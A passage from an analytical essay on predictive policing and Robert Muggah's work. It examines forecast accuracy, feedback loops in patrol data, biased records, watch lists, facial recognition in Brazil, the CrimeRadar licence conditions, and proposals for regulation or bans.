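In 2023 Aaron Sankin of The Markup investigated forecasts that Geolitica, formerly PredPol, made for a police department in New Jersey. His team compared them with crimes reported to the police and found that fewer than 1% were correct. According to the R Street Institute, the city was Plainfield and there were roughly 23,600 forecasts.

Plainfield's figure is not directly comparable with Kent's 8.5%, because it is the share of forecasts that came true, whereas Kent's is the share of crimes that fell inside the boxes. Most forecasts for a small box and a short period will be wrong even if the software is better than chance. Suppose a town has 700 boxes and three crimes per shift, each in a different box. A box chosen at random would be right about 0.4% of the time. Software that was right 0.9% of the time would be about twice as accurate but still wrong about 99 times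 out of 100. The result therefore undermines any claim that the software predicts individual crimes, but it does not show whether the software is better than an analyst's map.

Another possible defence is that patrols prevented the crimes the software had correctly forecast. Joel Caplan, a criminologist at Rutgers University, told Sankin that predictions are "only proven right if you never fix the problem". But even if patrols had prevented half of the crimes in the flagged boxes, fewer than 2% of the forecasts would have been right without the patrols. Police officials said they learned nothing new from the software.

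What officers do at a flagged location may matter more than the forecast. For an earlier investigation, Sankin and his colleagues asked 38 police departments what they told officers to do there. None mentioned looking for the cause of the problem, and some suggested that officers sit in their cars and do paperwork.

Caplan helped develop risk terrain modelling, which is more useful for finding causes. Newark, New Jersey, used it to choose where to hand out flyers reminding drivers not to leave unlocked cars unattended, and Caplan says car theft fell by nearly 50%. He has an interest in the method's success, as PredPol's founders had in theirs, and he had no figures for how another Newark programme, which renovated abandoned properties, affected crime. But the R Street Institute reports that crime also fell in evaluations in Chicago, Kansas City and other cities where agencies used the method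 to target tailored measures. These evaluations test the map and the measures together, so some of the benefit may come from the flyers or repairs, which a city could also have targeted with a simpler map.

Rigorous evidence on place-based forecasting is still scarce. A 2024 systematic review, which the institute summarizes, screened 161 studies and found only six that met its strongest standard, a randomized field test that accounted for displacement. In its own 2026 assessment, the institute concludes that predictive policing is "promising, but not yet proven as a standalone investment". Hot-spot policing has much better support. Where place-based forecasting has worked, it has mostly amounted to hot-spot policing, so it is hard to tell what the algorithm adds.

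Edler reaches a similar view, citing analysts who expect only an incremental gain for police who already map crime. He also points out that officers often resist new systems or adapt them to their own purposes. São Paulo's Detecta, a surveillance system that cost about 28 million reais, was supposed to alert police to suspicious activity automatically. State auditors found that police rarely used it, and it produced many false alarms. At a demonstration for journalists, it mistook the shadow of a post on an expressway for a suspicious vehicle.

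A police force that does not yet map crime well may save money by improving its mapping first. Aguirre and colleagues themselves suggest that some departments would gain more from training analysts to plot crimes with standard, often open-source software than from buying an expensive forecasting package.

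## The risks Muggah warned of and the safeguards he proposed

Most of Muggah's warnings about crime forecasting appear in *Future Crime*, his 2019 paper with Aguirre and Badran, and most come with a remedy. For a place-based tool, the main danger is over-policing, which means giving an area or group more police attention than its true level of crime warrants. Software can cause this even if nobody who builds or uses it intends to discriminate.

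### How patrols create their own evidence

Police records mix incidents that residents report with incidents that officers find on patrol. Officers can only find incidents where they patrol. If software uses the incidents they find to decide where to send them next, it learns partly from the results of its own earlier recommendations. Danielle Ensign and colleagues, whose research Aguirre and colleagues summarize, called this a runaway feedback loop.

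A hypothetical city has two districts, North and South. If every patrol worked in North for a week, officers would find 12 offences that no resident had reported. If every patrol worked in South, they would find 10. Half the patrols would find half as many. Each week, the software divides the patrols in proportion to the offences officers found in each district the week before. A division that matched the true number of offences would give North 12 of every 22 patrols, or about 55%.

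Starting from an even split, officers find 6 offences in North and 5 in South, so North gets 55% of patrols in the second week. That is the right answer, but the software doesn't stay there. Officers now find 6.5 offences in North and only 4.5 in South, which raises North's share to 59%. After $t$ weekly updates, the ratio of North's patrols to South's is:

$$\frac{N_t}{S_t}=\left(\frac{12}{10}\right)^{t}$$

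North's share reaches 86% after ten updates and more than 97% after twenty, though 55% of the offences occur there throughout. This happens because the software treats the effect of extra patrols as extra crime.

The loop can also preserve an old bias without increasing it. If both districts had 10 offences to find but the police had always sent 80% of patrols to North, officers would find 8 there and 2 in South. The software would recommend 80% again, and no one could tell from the records that the districts had the same number of offences.

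Reports from residents reduce the distortion because they depend much less on where police patrol. If residents in the first example also reported 6 offences a week in North and 5 in South, North's share would settle at about 59%, which is closer to the truth but still too high. Ensign's team reached the same general conclusion, that reported incidents weaken the loop but cannot entirely remove it.

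Aguirre and colleagues therefore want police to label each incident as reported by a citizen or found by an officer on routine patrol. They claim only that this would "help mitigate" the loop, and that caution is justified because the labels have no effect until someone changes the forecast to use them. An analyst could forecast from residents' reports alone, which would give North the correct 55%. But the forecast would then miss offences that people seldom report, such as carrying an illegal gun. It would also be wrong if people in South trusted the police less and reported only 2.5 offences a week instead of 5, which would raise North's share to 71%.

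Another option is to divide the number of finds by the share of patrols that made them. In the second week of the example, 6.5 offences found by 55% of patrols would count as about 12, and 4.5 found by 45% would count as 10. The police need to record where officers went as well as what they found, and the method fails in places where they never go. The Igarapé Institute's fairness tests on police CrimeRadar are meant to avoid feedback loops, but the institute does not explain how they do so or say whether the police in Santa Catarina labelled their incidents.

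It is hard to know how often such loops occur in practice. *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*, a review focused mainly on the United States, finds remarkably little evidence either that the tools discriminate or that they prevent crime. Police in Los Angeles chose PredPol partly because it did not use arrest records, hoping to avoid a self-fulfilling prophecy. But according to the review, crime reports can also come from officers who went looking for crime, so leaving out arrests does not necessarily break the loop.

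### Records that leave people out

Even a system that uses only emergency calls can favour some residents over others. The same review describes research on New Delhi, where police use maps of predicted hot spots. Wealthier people there may make a disproportionate share of the calls, and they may also be better at giving the details the software needs. A poor district could then look safer than it is and receive too few patrols.

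Aguirre and colleagues want police departments to check their data before adopting a forecasting tool, and to find out whether their staff can do so. Reports should include precise addresses and coordinates. Departments should also deal with under-reporting and make sure people from all neighbourhoods and social groups trust the emergency line enough to use it.

A department can add coordinates to its reports fairly quickly, but trust may take years to build. Read strictly, the advice would rule out forecasting in any city with neighbourhoods where people avoid the police. Rio is one such city, and the public app left out many of its favelas. A commander with a patrol map cannot avoid the problem by leaving areas blank, because he still has to decide how many officers to send there. *Future Crime* sets no minimum standard for the data and does not ask for a victim survey, which would help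 by asking a sample of residents about crimes they had not reported.

Some crimes are a poor fit for these maps. Aguirre and colleagues give the example of domestic violence, which is seldom concentrated in particular locations. A police force that judged its success by crime in the flagged squares might neglect violence in the home, and better data checks would not prevent that.

### Secrecy and cost

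To address the black box problem, Muggah wanted more than published code. In the 2016 article, which the Igarapé Institute republished, he called for independent audits of both algorithms and data, with compliance requirements and protection for whistle-blowers. The Oakland study is a good reason to audit the data as well as the code. Whistle-blowers are useful because an officer may know which incidents his colleagues left out of the database that an auditor examines. Muggah did not specify who would appoint the auditors or what would happen to a system that failed.

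Muggah had earlier hoped that open-source platforms would displace proprietary ones, but by 2019 he and his co-authors were asking for less openness. They wrote that vendors "understandably seek to protect their source code" and that citizens should be able to see inside the black box "where possible". A stricter rule would also have applied to the public CrimeRadar app, which relied on a partner's proprietary software.

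They also warned police that secrecy could create legal problems, citing a European rule against decisions based solely on automated processing that have an adverse legal effect on someone. The rule allows such decisions if the law provides safeguards, including a right to human intervention. *Future Crime* places the rule in the General Data Protection Regulation, but it belongs to a separate directive on police data. The rule would rarely affect a patrol map, because the forecast concerns a place and a commander decides how to respond.

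Using trained analysts and simple mapping software to cut costs suits small forces in poorer countries, which may struggle to pay for both data storage and a forecasting package. It also reduces secrecy, since an analyst can explain an ordinary map to a resident. But it doesn't help with over-policing, because an analyst who maps the incidents officers found on patrol can send them back to the same streets even without an algorithm.

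### Watch lists and facial recognition

Muggah and his co-authors worried more about person-based forecasting, partly because a mistake affects a named individual. In Chicago, for example, police visited and warned Robert McDaniel, who had only a limited criminal record, because the algorithm behind the city's heat list had flagged him. According to the R Street Institute, the city's inspector general later criticized the programme for unreliable scores, poorly trained staff and weak control over who could see the data. The programme had also attached consequences to arrests that never led to a conviction.

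Other lists had similar faults. *Five Ethical Challenges* reports that the sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, gave people extra points for appearing in five or more crime reports, even as a victim or witness. Before 2019, roughly 38% of the people on the London police's Gangs Matrix had a risk score of zero. People on that list were more than twice as likely as others to be stopped and searched, although this does not prove that the list caused the stops.

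*Future Crime* offers no specific remedy for such lists. It recommends in general that forecasts complement officers' experience and intuition without replacing them. That is sensible for a patrol map, because a commander can compare the forecast with what he knows of the streets. It gives less protection to someone on a list, because officers may treat that person as a suspect, as some in Chicago may have done.

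Facial recognition identifies people instead of forecasting crime, but police can combine it with predictive policing. Aguirre and colleagues describe a pilot in the Chinese city of Chongqing that analysed camera footage to track suspects and predict crime. They worried about false matches and whether people could challenge them. They also noted that members of Brazil's new government had visited China to study the technology.

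Brazil went on to adopt facial recognition widely. In *Sistemas de IA no serviço público e em infraestruturas críticas*, a presentation to the congressional committee considering the country's AI bill, Pablo Nunes counted 442 projects that could monitor 87 million people. In Americas Quarterly's *AI in Latin America*, Natalia Cote-Muñoz describes an early project, a pilot that police in Rio began in 2019 and during which they detained the wrong woman for murder. The watchdog group O Panóptico found that 90% of the people arrested through the pilot were Black. The software may have misidentified Black people more often, but the figure could also reflect where police put the cameras or whose faces are in the database, and any of these would be a reason for concern.

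### The five licence conditions

The Igarapé Institute planned to offer police CrimeRadar to other forces on request, provided they accepted five conditions in the software licence. Aguirre and colleagues took the conditions from FAT/ML, a group of researchers and practitioners working on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning. The institute's page for the tool assigns responsibility for each one:

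| Condition | What it requires | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility and recourse | Give people a visible way to seek redress for harm, and name an official to deal with problems | Police |
| Explainability | Explain the forecasts and their data in non-technical terms | Police |
| Accuracy | Identify and record sources of error and uncertainty | Police |
| Fairness | Ensure that forecasts do not have discriminatory or unjust effects on different groups | Police |
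| Auditability | Let outsiders examine and criticize the algorithm, with documentation and suitable technical access | Igarapé Institute |

The institute promises to help police forces meet the conditions but names no independent body to check compliance and no penalty for violations. It could presumably withdraw the licence, but it would then be acting against a partner it had been helping, over a product it wanted more forces to use.

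Dividing responsibility between the police and the institute is also awkward. If the police found that the forecasts were biased, they might not be able to fix the algorithm, because the institute had designed it. The institute could not control how officers recorded incidents or treated people in a flagged square. It would be better to hold the institute responsible for errors in the model and the police for their records and conduct.

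Recourse would be difficult to use. A resident stopped in a red square would first have to learn that officers were there because of a forecast, and the conditions do not require police to tell him. Fairness also needs a clearer definition. If police send more patrols to a poor district because a forecast correctly predicts more robberies there, residents might suffer fewer robberies but more searches. The fairness condition gives no way to decide whether that is unjust.

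Auditability could make up for some of this, because an outsider could test the accuracy and fairness of the forecasts, but only with access to the police's records as well as the institute's algorithm. Aguirre and colleagues also promised a "social impact statement" documenting the whole development process, including the difficulties and how the team dealt with them. It is unclear whether the institute ever published it.

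### From licence terms to public oversight

In 2023 the Igarapé Institute and New America, a US think tank, formed a task force on predictive technology in lower- and middle-income countries. Its members included digital-rights advocates, officials, technology entrepreneurs and social scientists. The Global Innovation Fund, which had also listed the police version of CrimeRadar among its projects, partly funded the task force. *Global Task Force on Predictive Analytics for Security and Sustainable Development* (Muggah, Seiler and LaForge 2024) contains background papers for the task force's discussions. The papers do not necessarily reflect the members' views.

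In the papers, Muggah and colleagues distinguish a system's direct alignment, whether it does what its operator wants, from its social alignment, which concerns its effects on everyone else. They take the distinction from the economist Anton Korinek and his co-author Avital Balwit. A patrol map might reduce car theft, as a police commander wanted, while leading officers to stop more innocent people in the flagged squares. The commander may have little reason to consider that harm, so the licence was wrong to put the operator in charge of judging whether the forecasts were fair.

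Muggah and colleagues now looked to governments for enforcement. They recommended that governments assess a system's social impact before buying it, make the purchase transparent and let the public review it. Governments would reject bids for products that did not meet minimum ethical standards. They would also require outside audits for the riskiest uses and could demand better evidence from vendors, including randomized controlled trials. This improves on the 2019 conditions because a public authority can refuse to buy a tool, whereas a developer has an interest in supplying it.

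Such oversight requires money and experts, which poorer governments often lack. The papers suggest shared advice on purchasing and help from international lenders, and propose that audits match what a government can afford. Scaling audits this way could leave the least protection in the places where Muggah and colleagues expect regulation to be weakest. The papers also set aside privacy in data collection for lack of time, which is a large omission for a project that covers facial recognition.

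Muggah and colleagues admit that they rely heavily on North American and Western European studies and that there is little evidence on how these systems perform in the global South. A trial in Santa Catarina could have supplied some of that evidence. The papers mention the 2016 app and repeat the 2019 call for randomized trials, but they do not mention the Santa Catarina pilot.

The institute also worked with the Institute for Security Studies, an African research organization, on a manual for police leaders. The manual, Kelly Stone's *Implementing Responsible and Ethical Use of Crime Prediction Technologies* (2022), separates harm to individuals from harm to communities and society. An unlawful arrest harms one person, while heavy policing of petty offences can harm a whole neighbourhood. A police force that protects only individual rights may therefore miss much of the damage. Stone also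 lists the neglect of dangerous areas missing from the data, a risk that the five licence conditions do not mention.

### Regulation or a ban

Stone offers the manual as an alternative both to outright bans and to use without safeguards. This is close to Muggah's own position, and closer to some proposals for a ban than it seems. Cote-Muñoz, for example, would ban predictive policing and facial recognition only where they fail to meet standards for testing, transparency and local control. The practical difference is that Cote-Muñoz would stop a police force that ignored the standards from using the tool, while *Future Crime* mostly offers advice, which a force can ignore.

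Her approach gives a police force a stronger reason to produce evidence. Police CrimeRadar would have struggled to qualify because it had no published trial. But a government can sometimes drop a poor tool without a ban. Uruguay dropped PredPol within three years, Cote-Muñoz writes, after it proved no better than traditional methods.

Other critics want a ban whatever the safeguards. In January 2021, Oakland's city council voted unanimously to prohibit predictive policing and biometric surveillance. Amnesty International called for a ban on predictive policing in the United Kingdom, arguing that the tools, which most British forces use, discriminate against Black and poor people (Dodd, 2025, *Predictive policing is racist and should be banned, says Amnesty*). In Brazil, the campaign Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira ("Take My Face Out of Your Sights") seeks a total ban on police facial recognition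 (Expresso Carioca, *Uso do reconhecimento facial preocupa entidades*). Transport companies in Rio had just given the military police access to more than 1,000 cameras.

Audits cannot answer every objection of this kind. Duarte and Lobato, in *A política do policiamento preditivo*, argue that forecasting systems reflect a punitive view of crime that has gained ground since the 1980s, and make repressive policing look natural and legitimate. A perfectly accurate and open map could still have that effect if police responded to every red square with more stops and arrests. Supporters of regulated use would have to show that police use the forecasts in better ways, and that the benefit justifies the risk.

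The EU's ban on person-based forecasting applies only when an assessment rests solely on profiling or personality traits, and it does not cover a map like the police version of CrimeRadar. Place-based projects still draw criticism there. *Civil Rights Organisations Criticise Predictive Policing Projects* (Wahl, 2025) describes one example, a joint report by Statewatch and two Belgian human rights groups in April 2025.

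Brazil's AI bill, number 2338 of 2023, would regulate biometric systems in public security along with other uses of AI. The Senate approved it in December 2024, and the Chamber of Deputies set up a special committee the following April, according to O Jacaré's *Estudo aponta riscos de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial* (2025). A federal ordinance, number 961 of 2025, also set principles for police technology, but different levels of government have not applied them consistently. As with the CrimeRadar licence, a police force can accept a principle without anyone making sure that it complies.

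### Muggah's more recent statements

Muggah's later writing gives more attention to the political dangers of AI. In *AI and the Global South* (2023), Muggah, Seiler and LaForge warned that powerful predictive tools would strengthen surveillance by authoritarian regimes. This problem is harder to fix than a badly designed licence, because such a government may want the uses that the safeguards are meant to prevent.

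He does not seem to have announced any change of view on police forecasting in 2025 or 2026. In February 2025 he co-wrote a Foreign Policy article about how AI and other technologies help organized crime. Small Wars Journal's *The Coming Golden Age of Crime* (2025) introduces the article. After an October police raid in Rio killed more than 120 people, he discussed Brazil's coming elections with Luisa Leme in *What's on the Table for Brazil's Security Issues ahead of 2026 Elections?*. He asked how to "raise the cost of irresponsible proposals" on security and reward those backed by better evidence.
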